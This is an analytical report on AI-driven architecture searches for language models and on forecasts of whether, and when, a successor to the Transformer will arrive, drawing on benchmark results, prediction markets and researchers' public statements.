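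This comparison is fairer than ASI-Arch's because each design received the same amount of compute, so slower designs saw less text. Only one design reached the larger test, so its result there was not selected as the best of many. At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN had a lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet-2 on Wikipedia text (15.74 against 16.05) and a higher average on common-sense tests (54.5 against 52.7).

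CFDN's retrieval gain over Gated DeltaNet-2 varied widely between tests. During the search, CFDN scored 50.0% and Gated DeltaNet-2 28.9%, but that test only checked whether the model would continue a correct answer. When the models had to write the answers themselves, CFDN led by 4 points at 150 million parameters and by 0.4 points at 1.3 billion. Selection may explain part of the drop, since CFDN had the highest score of 63 designs on the first test.

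The paper also tests how the team is organised. On a scale where Gated DeltaNet-2 scores 0, the best design scored 1.04 with the full team, 0.54 without scientific backgrounds and 0.56 without private notes. These differences are weak evidence, because each arrangement seems to have run only once and the best of some 65 noisy results can vary a lot. The choice of score had a clearer effect. A search scored only on next-token prediction found a design with much lower perplexity on one text collection (46.4, compared with 52.3 for CFDN) but worse results on retrieval and common sense.

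### The cost of a clear answer

Both searches ended at a size where real differences between architectures are hard to detect. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens each, tuning every design separately. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, about the budget of the CFDN test, differences between architectures could nearly disappear, but they became measurable with ten to twenty times as much text. A run with 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000, so testing 1,773 designs at that size would cost about $177 million.

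Much of the gain from newer linear designs may also come from a simpler component, short convolutions. Allen-Zhu added Canon layers, which are short convolutions like Primer's that reach back three tokens. With these layers, plain linear attention with a forget gate matched his version of Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba-2. The designs that ASI-Arch favoured contained many short convolutions, which do nearly the same thing as Canon layers. This explanation would fit another ASI-Arch result, in which applying the system's design rules to other recurrent networks improved gated linear attention by 2.05 points but Mamba-2 by only 0.35.

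Standard benchmarks can also hide the main weakness of linear models. Allen-Zhu's linear models matched or beat Transformers on the usual average of 13 tests, yet all trailed Transformers of the same size at finding a birth year in 500 tokens of text. He recommends small artificial tasks that each measure one skill. Results on these tasks from models under 100 million parameters had predicted the results at larger scale, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. Agents running a search could score designs on such tasks, but they might then find designs that are good only at those tasks.

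### Searches over hybrid layouts

Other recent searches look for the best mixture of known layers without using a language model to propose designs. They use classical methods, but their search spaces include both recurrence and attention.

In 2024 the American company Liquid AI introduced STAR, an early example of such a search. STAR treats attention, convolution and recurrence as versions of one kind of layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. It writes each network as a string of numbers and evolves a population of these strings, scoring the networks on quality, size and the memory they need to generate text. Liquid AI reported that the resulting networks had better trade-offs between these measures than well-tuned Transformers and hybrids.

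More recent methods start from a trained Transformer and replace some of its attention layers. Choosing which ones is difficult because there are about 94 million ways to keep 9 attention layers out of 36, too many to retrain a model for each. For Jet-Nemotron (2025), NVIDIA trained one large network that contains many possible layouts and then searched within it. *DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jet-Nemotron's search stages used 200 billion tokens.

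DASH applies the method of DARTS to whole attention layers. It first trains a linear replacement for every attention layer of Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer Transformer. The candidates for each layer are full attention, attention over a 512-token window and linear attention. During the search, only their mixing weights change, and the loss has two parts:

loss = (difference from the original model's predictions) + λ × (attention cost)

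The search scores each layer at 1 for full attention, 0.125 for window attention and 0 for linear attention, so a layer that weights them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 scores about 0.24. After the search, DASH trains the selected layout to imitate the original model. The search takes 12.3 million tokens and about 20 minutes on one GPU, and preparing the linear layers takes another 100 million tokens. With that preparation included, DASH uses closer to 1,800 times fewer tokens than Jet-Nemotron, compared with 16,000 times fewer for the search step alone, though Jet-Nemotron's search also covered more than the layout.

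The scores below are for retrieval in texts of 4,096 tokens. The columns show how much attention each model could keep, measured in full-attention layers.

| Method of choosing layers | 5 layers | 9 layers | 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 44.1 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| Best earlier selection method | 70.8 | 86.3 | 90.6 |
| DASH | 73.6 | 87.6 | 91.4 |

Choosing the layers well matters much more than using DASH to choose them. With full attention in 9 of 36 layers, the proportion that Kimi K3 and several other large hybrids use, even spacing scores almost 19 points lower than DASH. In a trained Transformer, certain layers already do most of the retrieval, and removing full attention from them does harm. A model trained as a hybrid from the start can learn to retrieve in whichever layers have full attention, so K3's regular pattern isn't necessarily a mistake.

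FlashMorph, a method developed partly at ByteDance, selects layers using 20 million tokens of artificial retrieval problems (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*). *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a flaw in FlashMorph that DASH shares to some extent. Two kinds of attention in a mixture can make up for each other's errors during the search, but the finished model has only one kind in each layer. The new version therefore samples complete layouts and lets the model's weights adapt to them during the search. It scored 2.4 points higher than FlashMorph on retrieval and took at most 3.6 GPU-hours, even for a model with 8 billion parameters.

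### AlphaEvolve and faster code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) changed how Google trains its large models, but not their architecture. AlphaEvolve is a program in which Gemini models rewrite code and an automatic test scores each version. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made that step of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. The step must therefore have taken about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a low-level GPU program for attention up to 32.5% faster.

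In both cases the network computes the same function as before and needs the same number of training operations, so the gain test would show no improvement. Such work may even strengthen the Transformer's position, because every speed-up for attention raises the standard a new design must meet.

### Large deployed models

None of these papers reports that a large deployed model uses an architecture found by a language model. Jet-Nemotron comes from an automated search and has been released, but the larger of its two models has only 4 billion parameters. A laboratory that used such a design in a closed model might not disclose it.

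The search result that most resembles a feature of a large open model is the short convolution that Primer's search added to attention in 2021. Allen-Zhu notes that two recent open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, apply short convolutions in nearly the same place. Inkling applies them to keys and values, and Marin only to keys. Their developers may not have taken the idea from Primer, since people had also designed recurrent layers with such convolutions by hand.

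## How well have people predicted the next architecture?

The best-known forecast about the Transformer's future is a bet between two researchers. By October 2022 Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, had bet against Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard. According to Manifold, which runs a prediction market on the outcome, Frankle is betting that a "Transformer-like" model will "continue" to be the state of the art on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

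### Why Rush bet against the Transformer

In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Rush explained his side of the bet. While preparing a talk for students on what had changed about Transformers in five years, he had concluded that nothing important had. He said the innovations were in data and pre-training, and code from 2017 was still close to current practice. He wondered whether that would be true for another five years. He had also become interested in S4, an early state-space model that did well on several tasks and had a very different design from the Transformer. He said one could argue that it was closer in spirit to a recurrent network.

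Rush said he was optimistic about how science explores. He wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a laboratory with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new. His position was a little awkward, since Hugging Face was best known for promoting Transformers.

Even so, he expected to lose. Training a very large model means planning years ahead, collecting the compute and building the systems, so he guessed that developers would not risk major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also said that chip makers build the Transformer into their hardware because it works, which makes it more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. Potts added that high training costs discourage exploration, and that Rush's chances would improve if models became cheaper to train. Rush agreed that the bet was as much about the sociology of science as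 about language processing.

Among open-weight models, Rush's hope has proved more accurate than his guess. Five of the eleven leading open models that Tan and colleagues listed in September 2026 use linear attention in most layers. Linear attention is closely related to the Mamba layers that followed S4. The developers of these models did take the risk, but they kept ordinary or sparse attention in the other layers, which makes the wager hard to settle.

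### What counts as "Transformer-like"?

A trader on Manifold complained that the wager's web page contains no details. Another trader asked Rush whether a mixture of experts would count and reported his answer that it remains a Transformer as long as the experts are Transformers. Neither researcher ruled on hybrids such as Jamba when someone asked about them on the same page.

The table shows who would win the wager if a model of each design led the benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The three rules are possible readings of the wager, and Rush and Frankle have not agreed to them. The middle rule comes from Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, and the table applies it by counting layers.

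| Design of the leading model | Some layers use softmax attention | Attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing | Softmax attention does most of the mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention throughout, as in GLM-5.3 | Frankle | Frankle | Frankle |
| Three quarters linear attention, as in Kimi K3 | Frankle | Frankle | Rush |
| Mostly Mamba-2 with a few attention layers, as in Nemotron-H | Frankle | Rush | Rush |
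| Linear attention only | Rush | Frankle | Rush |

Kimi K3 is a Transformer under two of the rules and Nemotron-H under only one, although both use a recurrent memory in most layers and attention in the rest. They differ in what researchers call the recurrent layer. Under the middle rule, even the network in the last row, which has no softmax attention, would win the bet for Frankle.

Diffusion raises a similar problem. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model built mostly from self-attention blocks would count as a Transformer, Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to ask Frankle. Such a model would count as a Transformer under all three rules in the table. But under Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, text diffusion is a departure from the ordinary Transformer, so the same model could count as a Transformer on one question and as its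 successor on another.

"State of the art" is vague too, since the proposition names no benchmarks. A small real-money market, Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027*, avoids this problem by paying out if a diffusion model tops a single public leaderboard for text models by the end of 2026. This rule is easy to apply, but it reduces the state of the art to one ranking.

The wager is still open, and Frankle seems the more likely winner. The strongest models are closed, so outsiders may not know on 1 January which row of the table applies. The proposition is that the Transformer will "continue" to lead, so Rush would probably have to show that it no longer does. Rush has also sounded ready to concede unclear cases, and he agreed when Potts joked in 2022 that he could lose by being too generous.

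### The forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Other people have put probabilities on nearly the same proposition. On Metaculus, users submit forecasts without betting, and the headline figure is roughly the median. In May 2024 Aldred and elifland posted *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* on Metaculus, a question about who will lead on most language benchmarks. On Manifold, users trade with play money, and the price of a share in an outcome serves as its probability. The table gives the forecast probability that the Transformer will still lead on 1 January 2027.

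| Date | Metaculus | Forecasters | Manifold | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% | 13 | | |
| February 2025 | 90% | 16 | | |
| August 2025 | 92% | | 56% | 126 |
| October–November 2025 | 98% | 19 | | |
| April 2026 | | | 64% | 129 |

In August 2025, the only month with figures from both Manifold and Metaculus, their forecasts were 36 points apart. The headline wording can't explain the gap, because Manifold's "Transformer-like" is, if anything, broader than Metaculus's "transformer models", and a broader term should make a Yes more likely.

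Uncertainty about how the wager will be settled could explain part of the gap. Suppose a trader thinks the leading model has a 50% chance of being an ordinary Transformer, a 45% chance of being a hybrid and a 5% chance of being something else. The right price is 95% if hybrids count as Transformers and 50% if they don't. A price of 64% would then imply that the trader sees about a 31% chance that hybrids count. In that case, the Manifold price would partly reflect how traders expect two people to interpret one word.

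Both forecasts also reflect less participation than they appear to. Metaculus went from 72% to 90% while gaining only three forecasters, and its page still listed PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG, models from 2021 and 2022, as the current performance leaders. Manifold's market had 129 traders but gained only three between August 2025 and April 2026. The total traded rose from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money over that period, so very little trading moved the price by eight points.

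One of those traders sold a No position, arguing that AI research would mostly abandon the search for architectures and concentrate on better reinforcement learning. Another user commented on the market rather than the Transformer, writing that there were strong principled reasons for the price to stay at 50% for the next 24 hours.

Play money gives traders little reason to correct a wrong price. Anyone who believed the 98% forecast on Metaculus could have bought Yes on Manifold at 64% and expected to make about 53% by January 2027. If Manifold used real money, that return would probably attract buyers until the gap closed. With play money, a trader might rather bet on a question that closes next week.

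Two older questions support this explanation. Both asked whether Transformers would still lead language modelling around the end of 2025. In December 2024, Manifold's question stood at 68%, with 55 traders. A month later, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* stood at 87%, with 62 forecasters. Manifold's price was 19 points lower even though its rules strongly favoured the Transformer, allowing modifications and counting a close result as a Yes. By the last weeks of 2025, Manifold had reached 97% and Metaculus 94%. One would expect the gap to close near the deadline if traders were reluctant to tie up play money for a year.

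The Metaculus forecasts aren't fully consistent either. In autumn 2025, Metaculus gave Transformers a 94% chance of leading in December 2025 and a 98% chance of leading in January 2027. The second figure should be lower, because Transformers would have thirteen more months to lose the lead and the earlier question used the broader phrase "transformer derived". The first question had 66 forecasters and the second had 19, so a few points on either mean little. The 98% looks overconfident for a year in which hybrids were spreading.

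### Which predictions have come due?

Few older claims about architecture had a deadline. Rush, who worked on machine translation in 2017, told Potts that the Transformer was obviously useful at once because it raised translation scores by a sizable amount. He did not think he could have foreseen how important it would become elsewhere in machine learning. In papers from that year, Vaswani and colleagues compared translation scores, and Melis and colleagues compared recurrent designs with one another. A reader could have learned from them which network was ahead but not which would still be in use nine years later.

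Barnett's *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* is an early exception. He posted it on Metaculus in July 2020 with a deadline more than five years away. The table lists it with later forecasts.

| Forecast | Date of the figure | Probability | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-derived designs still lead language modelling (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 87% | December 2025 | Yes, judging by published designs |
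| The best language model is still recognisably a Transformer (Manifold) | December 2024 | 68% | Start of 2026 | Yes, judging by published designs |
| Rush loses the wager (Rush) | October 2022 | None given | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Transformers lead on most language benchmarks (Metaculus) | Autumn 2025 | 98% | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| A Transformer-like model leads, as in the wager (Manifold) | April 2026 | 64% | 1 January 2027 | Open |
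| A significant new architecture reaches the frontier (Manifold) | May 2026 | 28% | End of 2026 | Open |
| The most capable public multimodal model is Transformer-like (Manifold) | September 2025 | 63% | End of 2027 | Open |
| Transformers lose their dominance in deep learning (Manifold) | April 2026 | 15% | End of 2027 | Open |

The two "Yes" entries follow from the published designs of late 2025, when the best-documented strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, used attention throughout. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If both outcomes are Yes, Metaculus scores 0.02 and Manifold 0.10. Metaculus did better, but the two sites forecast almost the same event, so this is barely more than one test. The test was also easy, since predicting "no change" every year would have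 scored better than either site, although that method could never predict when a change would come.

Forecasters have sometimes taken a good result from a small model as a sign that the Transformer would soon lose its lead. In early 2025 Metaculus listed Eagle 7B, a recurrent model from the RWKV series, among the factors relevant to its question because the model had beaten some Transformers on benchmarks. None of the eleven leading open models of September 2026 relies on recurrent memory alone.

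The same thing happened in the Manifold market on a significant new architecture, which had 22 traders in May 2026. To count, a new design must differ meaningfully from an ordinary Transformer or combine one with other components in a significant way, be much better in some important respect, and be about equal to the leading models on most tasks. An automated trader estimated the chance at 75%, when the market price was 27%, because Mamba-3 appeared to meet all three conditions. Another trader told it to check the criteria again. That objection seems right, because Lahoti and colleagues showed Mamba-3 beating a Transformer at 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

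Kimi K3, which Moonshot released two months after that price, is a better candidate. It arguably meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful because Moonshot admits that K3 trails the best closed models.

The forecasts for the end of 2027 have even fewer participants. Manifold's question about multimodal models had 10 traders, and its creator will decide the answer by personal judgement. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* had six traders, who had exchanged about 155 units of play money. It resolves as Yes only if a new design displaces the Transformer in most of four fields, including computer vision, so the 15% forecast is compatible with a much higher chance of a change in language models alone. In February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 51% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI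 that matches people across most tasks, will be a Transformer. That question also depends on when AGI arrives, so it may not be settled for decades.

### What leading figures expect

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told students at Stanford on 14 February 2026 that he would bet there is another architecture to find, with a gain as big as the Transformer's over the LSTM. He offered this as advice about where to look for a breakthrough. The critic Gary Marcus quoted the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and pointed out that Altman did not claim to have found such an architecture.

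Marcus also read Altman's words as an admission that larger models of the current kind will not lead to AGI, which goes further than what Altman said. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), Altman told the same audience that current second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI. He apparently expects both AGI within a couple of years and a new architecture, without making one depend on the other. Marcus has a stake in the matter, because he has argued since 2022 that scaling would fall short and that researchers need new architectures.

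Dubach thinks Altman is probably right that something will follow the Transformer, and bases this mainly on the proof by Duman Keles and colleagues. That proof gives companies a reason to want a successor but little reason to expect anyone to find one.

Altman has mixed incentives for making this claim. The Stanford Daily cites a Reuters report that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion in cash through 2029, and the prospect of another leap may help it raise the capital it needs. But a cheaper architecture could come from a competitor and make OpenAI's spending on Transformers look wasteful.

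Nobody can score Altman's prediction as it stands, because it has no deadline. The size of the gain he predicted is also unclear, because estimates of the Transformer's own gain range from about 5-fold to roughly 700-fold. A successor with a 20-fold gain would meet his prediction on the lowest estimate but fall short of it on the highest.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the 2014 translation system built from LSTMs, is quoted in *Transformer* as calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He left OpenAI and co-founded a start-up, Safe Superintelligence, so he benefits if investors believe that new ideas matter more than the largest budget. His statement doesn't mention architecture, and a new training method could prove it right even if every model remained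 a Transformer.

Yann LeCun's position is a little easier to test. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He would be wrong if someone reached human-level AI by scaling alone. However, developers now also train models by reinforcement learning and connect them to tools, so he could reply that any success came from more than scaling. His start-up, AMI Labs, depends commercially on his being right. He could also be right without the architecture changing, since Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows his approach, is built from Transformers. The publication Transformer also reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that the doubts rest mostly on a hunch.

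Two of the Transformer's inventors have links to companies that are looking for alternatives to it. Llion Jones is "sick" of Transformers, according to the title of achow's Hacker News post, *'Attention is all you need' coauthor says he's 'sick' of transformers*. He is chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a start-up that would gain from a new direction in research. Łukasz Kaiser has vouched for the puzzle score of BDH-CQ, and he is an investor in and adviser to its developer, Pathway. Jones's remark expresses a preference, and Kaiser's replication supports one result on small puzzles, so neither is a forecast that can be checked against a date.

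## Can a change of architecture be forecast at all?

Forecasters usually count how often something has happened before, or they extend a trend. Both methods are hard to apply to a new architecture, because few architectures have ever succeeded and the next one might break the trend. Some researchers doubt that anyone can predict such a change, which they often call a paradigm shift.

### Is the Transformer a paradigm?

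The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm gives scientists puzzles to solve and the tools to solve them. A crisis begins when scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can solve worrying puzzles, which Kuhn called anomalies. He used the word "paradigm" in several senses. The broadest, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. A narrower one is the exemplar, a successful solution that others imitate.

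The Transformer fits the narrower sense. In *The Transformer Paradigm*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) call it an exemplar within deep learning, without a complete break from what came before. They see its novelty in how the network builds some of its weights from the current text. In attention, the keys and values computed from a prompt serve as these weights, so a different prompt changes the computation.

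This criterion is broad. An LSTM's gates, too, multiply its memory by numbers computed from the text, but Giunti and Garavaglia also require that a model process all the tokens in parallel, which an LSTM can't do. Linear attention seems to meet both conditions. If so, a developer could replace softmax attention with linear attention in every layer and stay within the same paradigm.

Kuhn's idea that a crisis precedes a change of paradigm fits 2017 poorly. Researchers had not lost confidence in the LSTM, and Melis and colleagues set records with it a month after the Transformer appeared. A forecaster who waits for a crisis could miss the next change. The computation that attention requires on long texts might count as an anomaly today, but developers have so far dealt with it by modifying the Transformer.

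### Counting past shifts

Suppose shifts happen at random at a constant average rate. If there have been k of them in T years, the chance of at least one more within five years is

P = 1 − e^(−5k/T)

The Transformer is one shift in the 29 years since the LSTM, which gives 1 − e^(−5/29), or 16%. Other ways of counting are just as defensible:

| What counts as a shift | Shifts | Period | Chance of another within five years |
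|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer replacing the LSTM | 1 | 29 years, from the LSTM's publication | 16% |
| The Transformer replacing the LSTM | 1 | 14 years, from the rise of deep learning in 2012 | 30% |
| Attention added to recurrent networks, the Transformer, and hybrids with linear attention | 3 | 29 years | 40% |

The 40% is the chance of a change about as large as adding attention to an existing network. People who ask whether the Transformer will be superseded usually mean a larger change, so the 16% is closer to their question. But the 16% is based on only one shift in 29 years, and a 95% interval for the rate gives a five-year chance between 0.4% and 62%.

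The rate may not be constant either. If research effort has doubled every five years since 1997, the next five years will contain about as much of it as the previous 29 combined. If the number of shifts per unit of effort stays the same, the chance rises to 64%. But ideas may also become harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that sustaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effort were only a quarter as productive as before, the chance would fall to 22%.

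A forecast must also specify whether it is dating an architecture's publication or its adoption, which can be years apart. The LSTM appeared in 1997, but Sutskever and colleagues built their translation system with it 17 years later. The update rule behind linear attention dates from the early 1990s and reached large open models only recently. The Transformer took about a year and a half to be adopted. A successor may therefore already be in print, in which case the forecast would be about when developers adopt it.

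### Extending the trend

Forecasters can measure how much training compute a given level of performance requires each year and extrapolate the trend without naming the next invention. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists three estimates of this trend in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Ho and colleagues, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the requirement halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a fourfold gain per year, which means halving every six months. A 2025 paper on the prices of open models implies a halving time of seven and a half months.

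Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, combine such a trend with two others. Hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Over five years, algorithmic improvements alone would contribute a factor of 243, whatever those improvements turn out to be.

The slope depends heavily on the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 60 a year, or 16 using the median of the slopes. The author forecasts a factor of 20 for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

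Even a reliable trend line would give little information about architecture. A new design with a tenfold gain would equal about two years of progress at a factor of 3 a year. If the past trend already includes the Transformer's gain, another such design could be part of the expected progress, but so could two years of better data.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady trend mostly to many small changes. In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues instead found that most of the improvement comes from a few changes whose gains grow with compute. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations they tested gave small gains that don't grow with scale. Together these gains give less than a factor of 10, under a tenth of the total improvement they extrapolate for 2025.

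The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Their fitted exponents imply that this growth multiplies the Transformer's gain over their rather weak LSTM by about 1.7 a year. One such change could therefore supply about half of a threefold yearly trend, measured on a logarithmic scale, but its contribution would stop if compute stopped growing.

If the trend comes from small changes, it should continue as long as researchers keep finding them. If it comes from a few large ones, extending it means assuming that compute will keep growing or that another rare invention will arrive in time. Forethought also concludes that a policy of restricting algorithmic research without restricting compute would probably not work.

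### Is prediction nearly impossible?

Genewein and colleagues call predicting "true" paradigm shifts "near impossible". They distinguish these shifts, such as completely new architectures or ways of training, from evolutions of the current paradigm, which many researchers are already pursuing with large models. They count recurrent memory for unlimited context as an evolution, so the hybrids of 2026 would be evolutions too.

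This makes the claim partly true by definition, because if an approach stops counting as a shift once many people work on it, only surprises can count. The Transformer itself was not a complete surprise in 2017. Attention was already standard in translation, and Gehring and colleagues had published a translation network without recurrence a month earlier. But nobody seems to have foreseen how successful the combination would be. Genewein and colleagues do make one conditional prediction, that a shift is likely when researchers can no longer improve the current paradigm.

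*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, also warns that extending trends can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Language models drafted most of its text, under the direction of human researchers who checked it. The review sorts expert views on AGI into three camps. Scaling maximalists, such as Amodei, expect current architectures with more compute to be enough for AGI, perhaps by the late 2020s. Paradigm shift advocates, such as LeCun and Marcus, think deep learning needs new ideas, which could take until the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics expect the economy to change slowly whatever the technology can do.

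The camps disagree about whether AGI needs a new architecture, which is a different question from whether one will arrive. A scaling maximalist could still expect AI systems to invent a cheaper successor within a few years, while some paradigm shift advocates doubt that current systems could invent the architecture that would replace them. Sarma and colleagues think training runs costing $10 billion or more will provide the best evidence on whether a new architecture is needed. If the resulting models handle unfamiliar problems robustly, there will be less reason to think it is, though a cheaper one would still be attractive.

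### A sudden change from a small group

In *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement* (2025), Byrnes argues that a new paradigm could arrive with almost no warning. He thinks language models will never reach AGI and that something closer to the human brain will. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design must fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes that also encode the rest of the body. Humans used their brains to invent farming, science and rockets, yet nobody knows how the cortex works. Byrnes concludes that a much more powerful learning algorithm exists and has not yet been found.

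Byrnes guesses that this algorithm would need about a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022, perhaps only one consumer graphics card. Tens of thousands of people could then build such a system. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but a system that had to work things out for itself would seem useless for a long time. Once it became impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. He expects the new paradigm in 5 to 25 years, and expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years.

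Byrnes concedes that inventions with huge profit potential rarely appear suddenly, many years after they became possible. He gives exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, but these examples don't show how often this happens.

One reader objected that only the success of language models gives people a reason to expect AGI soon, so anyone who expects those models to fail should not expect a better paradigm within 5 or 10 years. Another replied that compute had become cheap. By this reader's estimate, a brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and a training run of that size cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. Even so, on the basis of cheap compute alone, this reader would put the chance of a better paradigm within ten years no higher than about 25%. A rate of one shift in 29 years gives a similar figure, 29% over ten years, but for a much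 smaller kind of change.

Another objection is that RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba match the Transformer without clearly beating it, as one would expect if most gains came from scale. One reply is that these designs might share a limit that a truly different approach would escape. The evidence fits both explanations.

The claim about a single graphics card looks weakest. As one reader pointed out, the brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. At one byte each, they would need thousands of times the memory of a consumer card. Treating each connection as one parameter is very rough, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for the claim to hold.

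The Transformer's own history supports part of Byrnes's argument. Eight GPUs were enough to train the base model in 12 hours, so a small group could have done it. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds something similar in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the most effective innovations work best with a lot of compute. A small group could invent a design like that but might not be able to show that it was better.

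A thousandfold saving would be obvious even in a small test, so this doesn't refute Byrnes, but it does make his scenario look unlike any change so far. None of the alternatives to the Transformer described earlier has shown a gain of that size.

He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a code editor, and never become autonomous researchers. That now looks doubtful. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. Such systems might help a large laboratory find the next architecture, although their architecture searches so far have found only small improvements.

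### Signs to watch

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose observable triggers in advance instead of debating exact probabilities. For a new architecture, the most informative trigger would be a better scaling exponent, confirmed at several sizes. With the exponents of 0.100 and 0.093 from the earlier example, the two losses above the floor diverge by only 1.6% when compute grows tenfold and by 5% when it grows a thousandfold. A convincing test therefore has to span several powers of ten.

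Independent replication matters because most published changes to the Transformer have failed it, as in the tests by Narang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. The replication should also compare the new design with a well-tuned Transformer, not just another linear layer, as in Yandex's test of Kimi Delta Attention.

When a developer uses a design in its largest model, it is probably confident in that design, because a failed run wastes a great deal of money. Not using a design is weaker evidence of doubt, because chips and software built for the Transformer give developers a reason to wait even if an alternative is better.

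Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better exponent is visible before 60% of shifts and in 10% of cases where no shift follows within five years. Seeing one would raise the 16% estimate to 53%. If the result were three times as likely to be replicated when a shift follows as when none does, a replication would raise the estimate to 77%.

These signs would have given little warning in 2017. OpenAI and Google had adopted the Transformer by the end of 2018, but Kaplan and colleagues did not publish their comparison of its scaling with the LSTM's until 2020. Researchers now measure scaling routinely, so the evidence could come earlier, at least for designs that resemble current ones. In Byrnes's scenario, the large training runs and replications would come too late to give warning, and a more useful sign would be a small system that learned language or solved research problems without imitating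 human text.
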